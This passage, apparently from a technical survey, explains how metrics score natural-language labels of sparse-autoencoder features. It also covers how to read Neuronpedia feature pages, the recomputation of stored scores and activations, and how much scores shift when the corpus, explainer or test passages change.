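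All of these metrics concern the text that activates a feature. Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests a label for what the feature does. They cut passages off just after the first token on which the feature is active, and the model continues each one for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The scorer then reads each continuation and computes how probable the label is as a description of it:

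S = average of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

Here z is the label, i is a continuation written with the intervention, and g is one written without it. If the log-probability of "fruits and vegetables" is −6 after i and −9 after g, that pair contributes 3, so the intervention made the label about 20 times more probable. An irrelevant label should score about 0, and the scale has no fixed maximum.

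A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word over and over, and that effect is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust each intervention until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Intervention scores are comparable only when they use the same KL divergence.

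In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation. Each feature had a separate label for each score, so the correlation compares the best account of a feature's input with the best account of its output. Many features that got poor labels from their activating text had effects that were easy to describe. A repository that publishes only fuzzing scores could make these features look like failures.

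### Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

Detection scoring treats the feature's activations as the truth and tests the label's predictions against them. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) partly reverses this by treating the label as the definition of a concept and measuring how well the feature detects that concept. Boggust and colleagues later reimplemented its four measures to test semantic regexes.

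**Clarity** measures whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on natural text:

G = | 2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1 |

P is the share of all pairs in which the feature's activation on the concept passage, a_c, is higher than its activation on the other passage, a_n. If that happens in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8, so an AUC of 0.9 and a clarity of 0.8 describe the same degree of separation. Ties must count as half because many SAE activations are exactly zero. If ties counted as losses, a feature that was inactive on every passage would get the top score. Because clarity is an absolute value, a neuron that represents a concept by negative activations also scores well. A feature that separates the passages no better than chance has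 a clarity of 0, or slightly more in a small sample.

**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural text only. The scorer rates 500 passages, 50 from the strongest activations and 450 from four bands across the activation range. It gives a passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Puri and colleagues drop the passages rated 1 and compare the activations of those rated 0 with those rated 2.

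Dropping the unclear cases makes the test easier, and which cases count as unclear depends on the scorer. On Neuronpedia labels, GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but on only 45% of those it rated 1. Two teams using different scorers may therefore drop quite different passages.

**Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether the concept is the only thing that activates the feature strongly. The researchers sort the passages by activation, strongest first, and compute the average precision:

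AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

At each point j in the sorted list, the precision p_j is the share of passages so far that express the concept, and the recall r_j is the share of all concept passages found so far. Suppose the list has four passages, and the first and third express the concept. The precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, and recall rises by ½ at each, so AP = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83.

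Purity's chance level is roughly the share of passages in the list that express the concept. Ranking 500 passages at random gives a purity of about 0.10 if 50 of them express the concept and about 0.50 if 250 do. A broad label such as "nouns" therefore has a higher chance level than a narrow one.

**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. The model continues 50 natural passages for 30 tokens each, with the feature set to several strengths, some of them negative. A language model rates the continuations, and the researchers compute

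F = max( R_max − R₀, 0 ) / (1 − R₀)

R_max is the share of continuations that express the concept at the most effective strength, and R₀ is the share when the feature is switched off. If these are 20% and 2%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. Because R_max is the best result from six strengths, even a useless label can score slightly above 0 by luck. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept, and Puri and colleagues don't check whether the continuations still make sense. By default they run the test only on features whose clarity and responsiveness both reach 0.5, so an average depends on how the untested features are counted.

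The same feature can score low on one measure and high on others. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Sentences about belts didn't activate it, so clarity was low. In natural text, though, the passages that activated it contained the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity were high.

The averages below compare Neuronpedia's labels with new ones by Puri and colleagues for SAEs of two widths at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

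| Labels | SAE width | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Puri and colleagues tuned their prompts with these same measures, which may account for some of their lead over Neuronpedia. The wider SAE scores lower on all four measures with both sets of labels, so the tuning is less likely to explain the effect of width. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 2 9B, where the median detection score was 0.74 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.70 for one with 16,000. The models and widths differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a wide SAE has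 narrower features, which are easy to tell apart from random text but hard to describe precisely enough to write new examples.

Whether SAE features outscore neurons also depends on the measure. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored far higher than neurons on detection and fuzzing. Puri and colleagues found that SAE features scored higher on responsiveness and purity but lower on clarity, at 0.57 against 0.67 for neurons.

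### Why the numbers have no common scale

A simulation score of 0.71 can't be compared directly with a detection score of 0.70, because the first is a correlation over tokens and the second is the share of correct answers about passages.

| Metric | What the score compares | Range | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | activations on tokens | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | passages | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
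| Detection as in Karvonen and colleagues | passages, 10 of 14 random | 0 to 1 | 0.71 for always "no" |
| Fuzzing | passages with marked tokens | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Intervention | pairs of continuations | no fixed limits | about 0 |
| Clarity, responsiveness | pairs of passages | 0 to 1 | about 0 |
| Purity | a ranked list of passages | 0 to 1 | share of concept passages |
| Faithfulness | sets of continuations | 0 to 1 | about 0 |

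Rescaling every metric so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 would change the detection score from 0.70 to 0.40 and leave the simulation score at 0.71. This would give the metrics the same chance level, though on some tests a scorer can beat chance without reading the label. It would not correct for the choice of passages, which can change a score just as much.

Suppose a feature activates only on the word "court" in passages about tennis. One label is "the word 'court'" and a better one is "the word 'court' in tennis". Each test has ten activating passages and ten non-activating ones (negatives), and the scorer applies both labels without error. The tests differ only in where the negatives come from.

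| Label | Random negatives | Negatives about law courts |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'court'" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "the word 'court' in tennis" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten random passages are unlikely to contain the word "court", so both labels get a perfect score. When the negatives are about law courts, the first label wrongly matches all ten and its score falls to ½ (1 + 0) = 0.50. As with the two contract features earlier, scores measured against different negatives can't be compared.

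Paulo and colleagues make this argument about their own tests, though they don't measure the size of the effect. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random negatives rarely contain the word that matters. They expect the problem to grow as SAEs get wider and features get more specific. They suggest taking negatives from passages that activate similar features, those with nearby directions in the model. They also cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from such neighbours.

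A label's usefulness for searching ordinary text also depends on how often its feature is active. Suppose two labels both score 0.90 in detection, with 90% accuracy on both active and inactive passages. The first feature is active in one passage in ten and the second in one in a thousand. Half of the passages that the first label picks out will activate its feature. For the second label, fewer than 1% will, because every thousand passages contain only one active passage and about 100 false alarms. Detection tests usually use a fixed mix of active and inactive passages, so their scores don't reflect this difference.

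The metrics rank labels in somewhat different orders. Paulo and colleagues compared the rankings of 800 labels using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Fuzzing agreed fairly well with simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73), but detection and simulation agreed much less (0.44). The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels fit their passages. Fuzzing came closest to the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Fuzzing looks like the best single metric on these results, though van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every pipeline change they tried.

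Labels selected for high scores on one metric can score worse on another. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of Transluce's neuron labels with the highest simulation scores. Their clarity and responsiveness were only slightly higher than in the full sample, and their purity was lower.

### Scores and causal effects

According to Paulo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the scores then in use did not capture how well a neuron's label predicts the effect of intervening on that neuron. SAEs raised hopes of better results because researchers often use their features for steering, which means strengthening a feature to push the model's output towards a subject.

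Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better-scoring labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 features. For each SAE, they scored the labels of 1,000 features with Karvonen and colleagues' version of detection, then randomly chose 100 features to steer with.

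In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions while the researchers strengthened one feature. They tried six strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and measured the result on the other five. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

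steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that strongly expresses the concept but is unreadable scores 0, because a harmonic mean is 0 when any of its component scores is 0.

The researchers then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. This is the share of pairs in which the SAE with better-scoring labels also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the SAE with better-scoring labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

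The link varied by model, from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen. It was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared among those with several hundred. Each of these sparsity groups had only 15 SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain.

Some of the positive link may come from the labels. If the judge looks for the concept that the label names, a wrong label lowers both the detection score and the steering score, even when the feature has a strong and consistent effect. The study also compares averages over whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring of two features in the same SAE is better for steering.

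Many features barely affect the output, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these obscured the result. They strengthened each feature, measured how much the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens changed, and kept the features with the largest changes. This selection improved steering scores by an average of 53% over selection by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected features, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to about zero. Measuring effects directly is therefore a better way to find features that control a model's output than sorting a repository by label score.

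## Reading an entry in a public repository

Many of the studies above took labels or examples from Neuronpedia, and anyone who wants to compare two open models without running a pipeline will probably start there. Each feature has its own page. Some fields describe the model, and others record choices someone made when training the SAE or writing the label. The page lacks some of the information needed for a comparison.

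### From a labelling game to a public database

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site used OpenAI's labelling code and data and soon became a game in which players wrote labels for neurons and a language model scored them. Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. However, the players were competing on leaderboards, so they had a reason to word their labels to suit the scorer.

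In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and, with direction from Joseph Bloom, who trained a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, began using the site to host dashboards for researchers. A dashboard is a page for one feature, with its label, activating examples and statistics.

On 31 March 2025, Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run the site privately with their own model. A developer could use a private copy to show an examiner a closed model's features in the same format, without publishing them.

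In late 2026, Neuronpedia lists more than five terabytes of data and 40 models from seven developers: Google, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. The models range from GPT-2 small to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model can be on the list without having labelled SAE features, because the site also hosts other kinds of data. The list of releases includes no SAE for DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the other data includes 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

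A model's SAEs often come from someone other than its developer. Google trained Gemma Scope for its own models, and Alibaba released Qwen Scope. But the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B come from EleutherAI and from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, and the one for Llama 3.3 70B comes from the company Goodfire. An independent researcher, Andy Arditi, trained those for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Someone who compares Gemma with Llama on Neuronpedia is therefore also comparing Google's SAEs with those of groups outside Meta.

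### The fields of one feature page

One feature of Gemma 2 2B has the address gemma-2-2b/1-gemmascope-res-16k/14906. According to the documentation for Neuronpedia's Python library, such an address consists of a model, a source and an index. Here the source is the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream at layer 1. The index is the feature's position in that SAE's list, so feature 14906 of another SAE is unrelated to this one.

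The table sorts the fields on Neuronpedia's page for the feature.

| Field | Entry | What kind of information it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | fact about the model |
| Layer | residual stream, after layer 1 | choice of the SAE's trainer |
| Dictionary | 16,384 features, about 102 active per token | choice of the SAE's trainer |
| Label | "terms related to density in various contexts", especially electron and particle density | product of the pipeline |
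| Method and explainer | OpenAI-style prompt, GPT-4o mini | pipeline choice |
| Dashboard text | 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile | pipeline choice |
| Activating examples | passages from the dashboard text | fact about the model and SAE, on chosen text |
| Output tokens | "density", "densities", "electron" and others | fact about the model and SAE |
| Density | 0.085% | fact about the model and SAE, on chosen text |
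| Score | none | missing |
| Passages the explainer read | not shown | missing |
| Beginning-of-sequence token used or not | not shown | missing |

Several of these fields need care even when they look like plain facts.

**Layer.** The hook name is the reliable field for identifying the layer, because it gives the exact place in the model's code that the SAE reads. This Gemma SAE reads the residual stream after layer 1, but a GPT-2 small SAE on Neuronpedia whose source name begins with 6 reads the stream before layer 6, which is the output of layer 5. Someone who matches layers by the number in the address would be off by one. The page's headings can also be misleading. One Pythia entry has the heading "MLP Post", a usual name for the activations of the neurons themselves, but the hook name places the SAE at the output of the whole MLP block.

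The Gemma page lists the SAE's architecture as "jumprelu" and its activation function as "relu". A JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Anyone who rebuilt the feature from the activation function field alone would omit the threshold, so the feature would be active on more text than the page reports.

The page lists the ten output tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, under "positive logits", and the ten it suppresses most, under "negative logits". The calculation is much the same as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' VocabProj and uses the weights rather than a corpus. The feature's top tokens are spellings of "density", and the list also includes the Chinese word for it.

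The calculation follows only the direct path to the output, and 24 more layers process the stream after layer 1, so the list does not establish that the feature makes the model write "density". Gemma 2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the list in an early layer may mainly reflect the input word that activated the feature.

The tokens a feature promotes and suppresses can be more informative than its label. One Gemma Scope 2 entry has the label "documentation links and related topics". Its direction promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" and suppresses "documentation" and "official". This fits a feature that activates just after a link to documentation and helps predict the headings that follow. The label doesn't mention predicting headings.

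The promoted tokens on the GPT-2 small entry include "enhagen", "coin", "happiest" and "burgh". They have no obvious connection with each other or with the feature's label, "phrases related to technical descriptions or explanations". When a label is vague and the promoted tokens are unrelated, there is good reason to read the examples before using the feature in a comparison.

**Density** is the share of the dashboard's tokens on which the feature is active. The Gemma dashboard has about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature's density of 0.085% is about 4,000 tokens. The GPT-2 feature's density is 2.814%, about 33 times as high, but its dashboard uses 1.6 million tokens of OpenWebText. Part of that gap could come from the difference in text. For instance, a feature for programming code would have a lower density in web articles than in the Pile, which contains a lot of code.

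The person who builds the dashboard chooses the text. Decode Research's *SAE Dashboard* (2024), a tool that generates data for Neuronpedia's pages, has settings for both the dataset and the number of passages. The Gemma page lists a context of 1,024 tokens in the SAE's configuration but 128 for the dashboard. Given Paulo and colleagues' results with longer chunks, a dashboard with short passages may understate how often some features respond.

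Some entries have far less than this. In April 2025, a page for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 small SAEs showed "No Explanations Found" and "No Configuration Found", although it named the text used for the dashboard. A set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B also has no configuration on its page. In such cases, the page's address still gives a layer number, but not the width, training text or activation function.

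### One feature, several labels

Below each label, the page usually names the method and the explainer. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes the method on the Gemma page, which is OpenAI's 2023 prompt with Lin's changes for newer models. With this method, the explainer receives only activating text. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes an attempt to copy the method Anthropic used for features in its work on attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output. For this method, the explainer receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes a third prompt, meant for more capable explainers, that also combines text and output tokens but gives fewer instructions.

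Some labels on the site describe what activates a feature, and others mix that with what the feature promotes. Both kinds of label appear in the same place on the page and in the same search results.

For easy features, it hardly matters which explainer wrote the label. A layer-16 feature of Gemma 2 2B has three labels from three explainers: "references to density in various contexts", "density" and "density of things". For another feature at the same layer, from a wider SAE, GPT-4o mini wrote "demographic statistics related to population density and housing in specific locations", while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "ratios, rates, or density". The first label suggests a feature about towns and the second a feature about quantities. If another developer's model had a feature for ratios in general, it would look like a match under the second label but not the first. The explainers also used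 different methods, so the labels alone don't show whether the model or the prompt caused the difference.

Features normally have more than one label in at least one heavily studied SAE. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) collected all 105 Neuronpedia labels for 49 features of GPT-2 small, and every feature had at least two. Chen tried to pick the best label for each feature by scoring all of them, but ten passages per feature were too few. When Chen split a set of passages into two halves and scored the labels on each, the best label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of features.

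Users can also write labels and vote on them, according to *SAE Features*, an older page of Neuronpedia's documentation. A reference to "Neuronpedia's label" for a feature is therefore incomplete unless it names the labeling method and the explainer.

### Scores on the page and scores in the record

Many labels have no score. On one GPT-2 small entry, GPT-4o mini's label "structured data formats or code snippets" has an average score of 89. An older label by GPT-3.5 Turbo, "pieces of code or structured text", has none. The two labels mean nearly the same thing, so the missing score does not indicate the older label's quality.

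Scores on the site go up to 100, and users can click on a score to see how a model produced it. The number alone doesn't identify the metric. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* defines the site's fuzzing score as balanced accuracy and gives its settings as 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The runs that Chen examined for GPT-2 small had 20 activating and five non-activating passages:

score = ½ (correct activating / 20 + correct non-activating / 5)

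Suppose the scorer gets 18 of the 20 activating passages and 4 of the 5 non-activating passages right. The score is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. One more mistake on a non-activating passage lowers it to 0.75, whereas one more on an activating passage lowers it only to 0.825. With 100 passages of each kind, one mistake would lower the score by 0.005. In these runs, a gap of 0.1 between two features can come from a single answer.

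Chen found many scoring runs for only one SAE, the layer-8 residual-stream SAE that Bloom trained for GPT-2 small. Chen drew 500 of its features at random and found 1,001 runs for them: 500 by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 500 by Llama 3.1 70B and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the first 1,200 features of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, only 12 had any runs, 27 in all. Anyone comparing Neuronpedia scores for Gemma 2 2B with those for another developer's model would have very few Gemma scores to use.

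The two main scorers, Gemini and Llama, had mean balanced accuracies of 0.864 and 0.812 on the same GPT-2 features. The test format also changed over time. The GPT-2 runs, from early 2025, use windows of 17 tokens, most of them centred on the strongest activation. The Gemma runs, from August 2025 to March 2026, use windows of 127 tokens, and the strongest activation can be anywhere in the window. Two fuzzing scores from the same site can therefore come from quite different tests. Chen also found that rules that don't use the label can beat the scorers on both kinds of test.

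Chen also recomputed each score from the scorer's stored answers, and the result differed from the displayed score in 112 of the 1,001 runs. The displayed scores averaged 0.845 and the recomputed scores averaged 0.838. If the other 889 match, the displayed scores in those 112 runs are higher by about 0.06 on average, which is enough to change the order of two features. Chen doesn't identify the cause.

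The stored answers are enough for that check, but not for repeating the test exactly, because the records don't show which tokens in each passage were marked. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the scoring program's code, and could only infer which version of the program was used.

OpenAI's neuron labels date from 2023 and describe an older model, but their record is more complete. For each neuron, the release contains the label, the test passages, and the true activation and GPT-4's prediction for every token. Chen used these files to recompute the scores of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and reproduced every published score almost exactly. The scores were low, with a mean of 0.160, and the match confirms only that OpenAI computed the correlations correctly. But the files at least let an outsider check whether a low score comes from a bad label or from an error in calculating or recording it.

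### Recomputing an activation

An examiner who doesn't trust the stored numbers for Gemma 2 or GPT-2 can run the stored passages through the model and check the activations directly, because the weights of both models and their SAEs are public. Chen did this for GPT-2 small, and whether it worked depended on one detail.

Many models receive a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. When Chen first ran the stored passages without it, the median correlation per feature between the results and Neuronpedia's values was only 0.082. With the token, the median was 0.978.

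This happens because language models tend to produce extremely large values at the first position, whatever token it holds. If the special token isn't there to take them, the large values fall on the first real word. In Chen's test, the model's activations at that word were 29.4 times the typical size, and the word received a median of 84% of all the activity in the SAE. In a passage of 17 tokens, one such value outweighs all the others. When Chen ignored the first position, the median correlation rose to 0.985 even without the special token.

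The remaining gap is probably due to missing context, since the stored passages are short pieces of longer texts. Chen also joined several passages and computed the activations on the joined text twice, once on Neuronpedia's server and once locally. The median correlation between the two was 0.999.

Pipelines treat the token differently, which affects comparisons. Neuronpedia's values match only when the token is present, while delphi, according to Chen, doesn't add it. If one team includes the token and another omits it, the same feature of the same model can appear to respond to different text. An examiner who checks carelessly could also wrongly accuse a developer of publishing false activations.

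### The main public label sets

The table lists the best-known sets of labels, along with Bloom's SAE, which is included for its scores. The dates are when the neurons or SAEs were released. A dash means the value isn't in the release's listing or records, though it may be in a developer's paper.

| Label set | Model | Units | Text for examples | Explainer | Scores | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
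| OpenAI's neuron release | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | – | GPT-4 | simulation, for every neuron | 2023 |
| EleutherAI's explanations | Gemma 2 9B and others | SAEs, 16,000 and 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | mainly Llama 3.1 70B | several metrics, on samples | 2024 |
| Bloom's layer-8 SAE | GPT-2 small | SAE | OpenWebText | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | fuzzing, at scale | 2024 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | SAEs, 16,384 features and more | the Pile | GPT-4o mini, some Gemini | fuzzing, for very few features | July 2024 |
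| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | SAEs and transcoders; SAEs of 16,000 to 1 million features for the 4B model | – | – | – | 2025 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs | – | – | – | July 2024 |
| Qwen Scope | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The last three rows contain little information, although they cover the newer models and two of the three largest developers in the table. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* lists Llama Scope and an EleutherAI SAE with little more than a name, an author and a month. The site's list of releases gives only Alibaba's name for Qwen Scope. Before using any of the three in a comparison, a reader would have to find the text and the explainer elsewhere.

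The dates can also mislead, because old SAEs can get new labels. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* dates Gemma Scope to July 2024, but some of its labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released a year later. Two people who look up the same feature at different times may therefore find different labels.

One model can also have several dictionaries. The same page lists three further releases for Gemma 2 2B, dated April, August and October 2025. For Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* describes a dictionary of about 262,000 features on the MLP at layer 23. A Gemma 2 9B SAE at layer 20 has 16,384 features on the residual stream. The Llama dictionary is 16 times as wide and reads a different part of the model, so the two are not a natural pair for comparing Meta's and Google's models, even though both models are mid-sized and the layer numbers are similar.

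### Features of closed models

None of these sets covers a closed model. OpenAI has trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, and both have written about the results, but Neuronpedia lists no Claude or Gemini models. Its only OpenAI models are GPT-2 small, gpt-oss-20b and CircuitGPT, a small research model.

Developers have been more willing to publish their methods than to give access to their main models. Anthropic released a library for tracing how features lead to an output, with an interface on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library works on popular open-weights models, and Anthropic's examples use Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Outsiders can't apply the method to Claude.

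What an outsider can check about a closed model depends on what its developer releases. If the developer publishes only a label and a few examples, a reader can judge whether the label fits those examples. If it also releases activations and the scorer's predictions, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 XL, a reader can recompute the score. Neither release would let the reader test the feature on new text, measure its density on another corpus or switch it off, because these require running the model. Comparing features from two developers depends mostly on such tests, since the developers will rarely have used the same text.

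### What the shared format covers

Neuronpedia gives every feature an address and a page in roughly the same layout. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes programmatic access to all of its data and complete downloads for some SAEs. An examiner can therefore write one program that collects labels, examples and output tokens for both a Google model and an Alibaba model, and can cite each feature by its address so that others can find it.

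The terms of reuse are less clear. Neuronpedia's fundraising page describes both code and data as MIT-licensed, which would permit almost any use. Chen, however, treated the data licence as unstated and plans to release hashes instead of the stored passages.

Entries share a format, but their labels can differ in who wrote them, the prompt used and the text they were based on. The site also doesn't apply the same scoring test to every SAE. Its main search compares a query with the wording of labels, so differences in labeling affect the results. A feature with no label can't appear, and one with a narrow label appears only for narrow queries. If a search for "contracts" finds ten features in one model and two in another, the models may differ, or one set of labels may be more complete.

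Neuronpedia also offers a search that doesn't depend on labels. The user enters a passage, and the site runs it through the model and lists the features that respond most strongly. Someone comparing two models could enter the same lease in both and read the examples for the features listed. The results would still depend on each SAE's width and layer, but not on the explainer. The search works only for releases where the site has enabled running the model, which excludes some, such as EleutherAI's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B.

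## How much scores move when the pipeline changes

Repository entries differ in corpus, examples, explainer and scorer, so anyone comparing them needs to know how much each choice can change a score. The most direct measurement so far is from van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026), who scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The scores of individual features often changed a great deal. Their overall result, that the pipeline matters more than the SAE design, is harder to interpret.

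### Earlier findings on explainers, scorers and text

Earlier work mostly compared medians over many features. Paulo and colleagues found that replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version as scorer, with the labels held fixed, lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70. Having the smaller model write the labels lowered the score by the same amount. A published score of 0.70 could therefore come from a weak explainer or a weak scorer. As Kim and colleagues point out, it could also come from a feature with no coherent pattern to describe.

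The corpus seemed to matter less, with a median detection score of 0.74 using RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 using the Pile. These comparisons did not measure whether individual features changed rank, which can happen even when the median stays the same.

### The experiments

Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times as large. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and used Gemini Flash to score every label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

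| Experiment | What changed | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | source of the passages | the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | which 10 of a feature's 100 strongest passages | 5 random draws |
| Explainer | model that writes the label | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | wording of a finished label | the original and 3 rewordings |
| SAE design | how the dictionary is trained | standard, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |

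The standard SAE uses a penalty to keep most features inactive. BatchTopK SAEs instead keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, here an average of 160 per token. Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one can also reconstruct the input. The first four experiments used the BatchTopK SAEs.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features:

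ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Between-feature variance measures how much features differ in their long-run average scores. Within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes when we rescore it under a changed condition, such as a new draw.

Suppose the between-feature variance is 0.02 and the within-feature variance is 0.06. Then

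ICC = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25

The standard deviation of scores is about 0.14 between features and about 0.24 between runs on the same feature. If one feature's long-run average is 0.14 higher than another's, a single run will rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time, assuming normally distributed noise.

If the noise comes from the choice of test passages, a larger test will reduce it. With ten times as many independent passages, the within-feature variance would fall to 0.006 and the ICC would rise to 0.02/0.026 = 0.77. An ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally easy to describe, which makes the between-feature variance small.

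Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC of at least 0.75 is good, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate and anything lower is poor.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
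| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

A variance can't be negative, but its estimate can fall below zero when features differ no more than they would from noise alone. The negative values in the table mean that the experiment found no stable differences between features.

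### What moves each metric

Detection was the most stable metric overall. Its ICC across explainers was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus, so switching between two explainers of similar capability made fairly little difference. However, its ICC across draws was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus.

The small number of test passages probably contributes to this. Each detection score rests on yes-or-no answers about 20 passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. In the draw experiment, that was about as large as the standard deviation of scores across features. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature on Gemma 2 9B and found a much wider spread, with the middle half of the features scoring between 0.63 and 0.85. Detection might be more stable in a test of that size, but they didn't measure it over repeated draws.

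Fuzzing had a poor ICC under every change, even when only the label's wording changed. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on it alone. But their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76. If the scorer can hardly do the task, its scores contain little stable signal for an ICC to measure. The low scores may come from Van der Ben and colleagues' harder version of the task, which puts the wrong marks inside activating passages. Some of the ICC estimates are also very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Pythia's fuzzing ICC across explainers runs from −0.13 to 0.65.

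Simulation and purity scores were consistent when only the wording of the labels changed, less consistent when the explainer changed, and not consistent at all across draws. The wording test may be too easy, because Gemini Flash wrote, reworded and scored the labels. When GPT-4o mini reworded the labels on Pythia, detection was still good at 0.87, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

All the ICCs across corpora were poor, but the scores aren't necessarily at fault. One Pythia feature had labels about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code. Each label could accurately describe what activates the feature in that corpus. A feature can also score higher on one corpus because it specialises in that kind of text.

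Van der Ben and colleagues reply that the ICC was poor even between the Pile and C4, which they treat as two general web corpora. This makes specialisation less likely to be the whole explanation, though the Pile also contains a lot of code. They took one sample of 320,000 tokens from each corpus (10,000 passages of 32 tokens), while Paulo and colleagues used about 30 times as much text. With samples this small, a second sample from the Pile might also have produced different top passages, and the experiment can't separate that effect from a difference between corpora.

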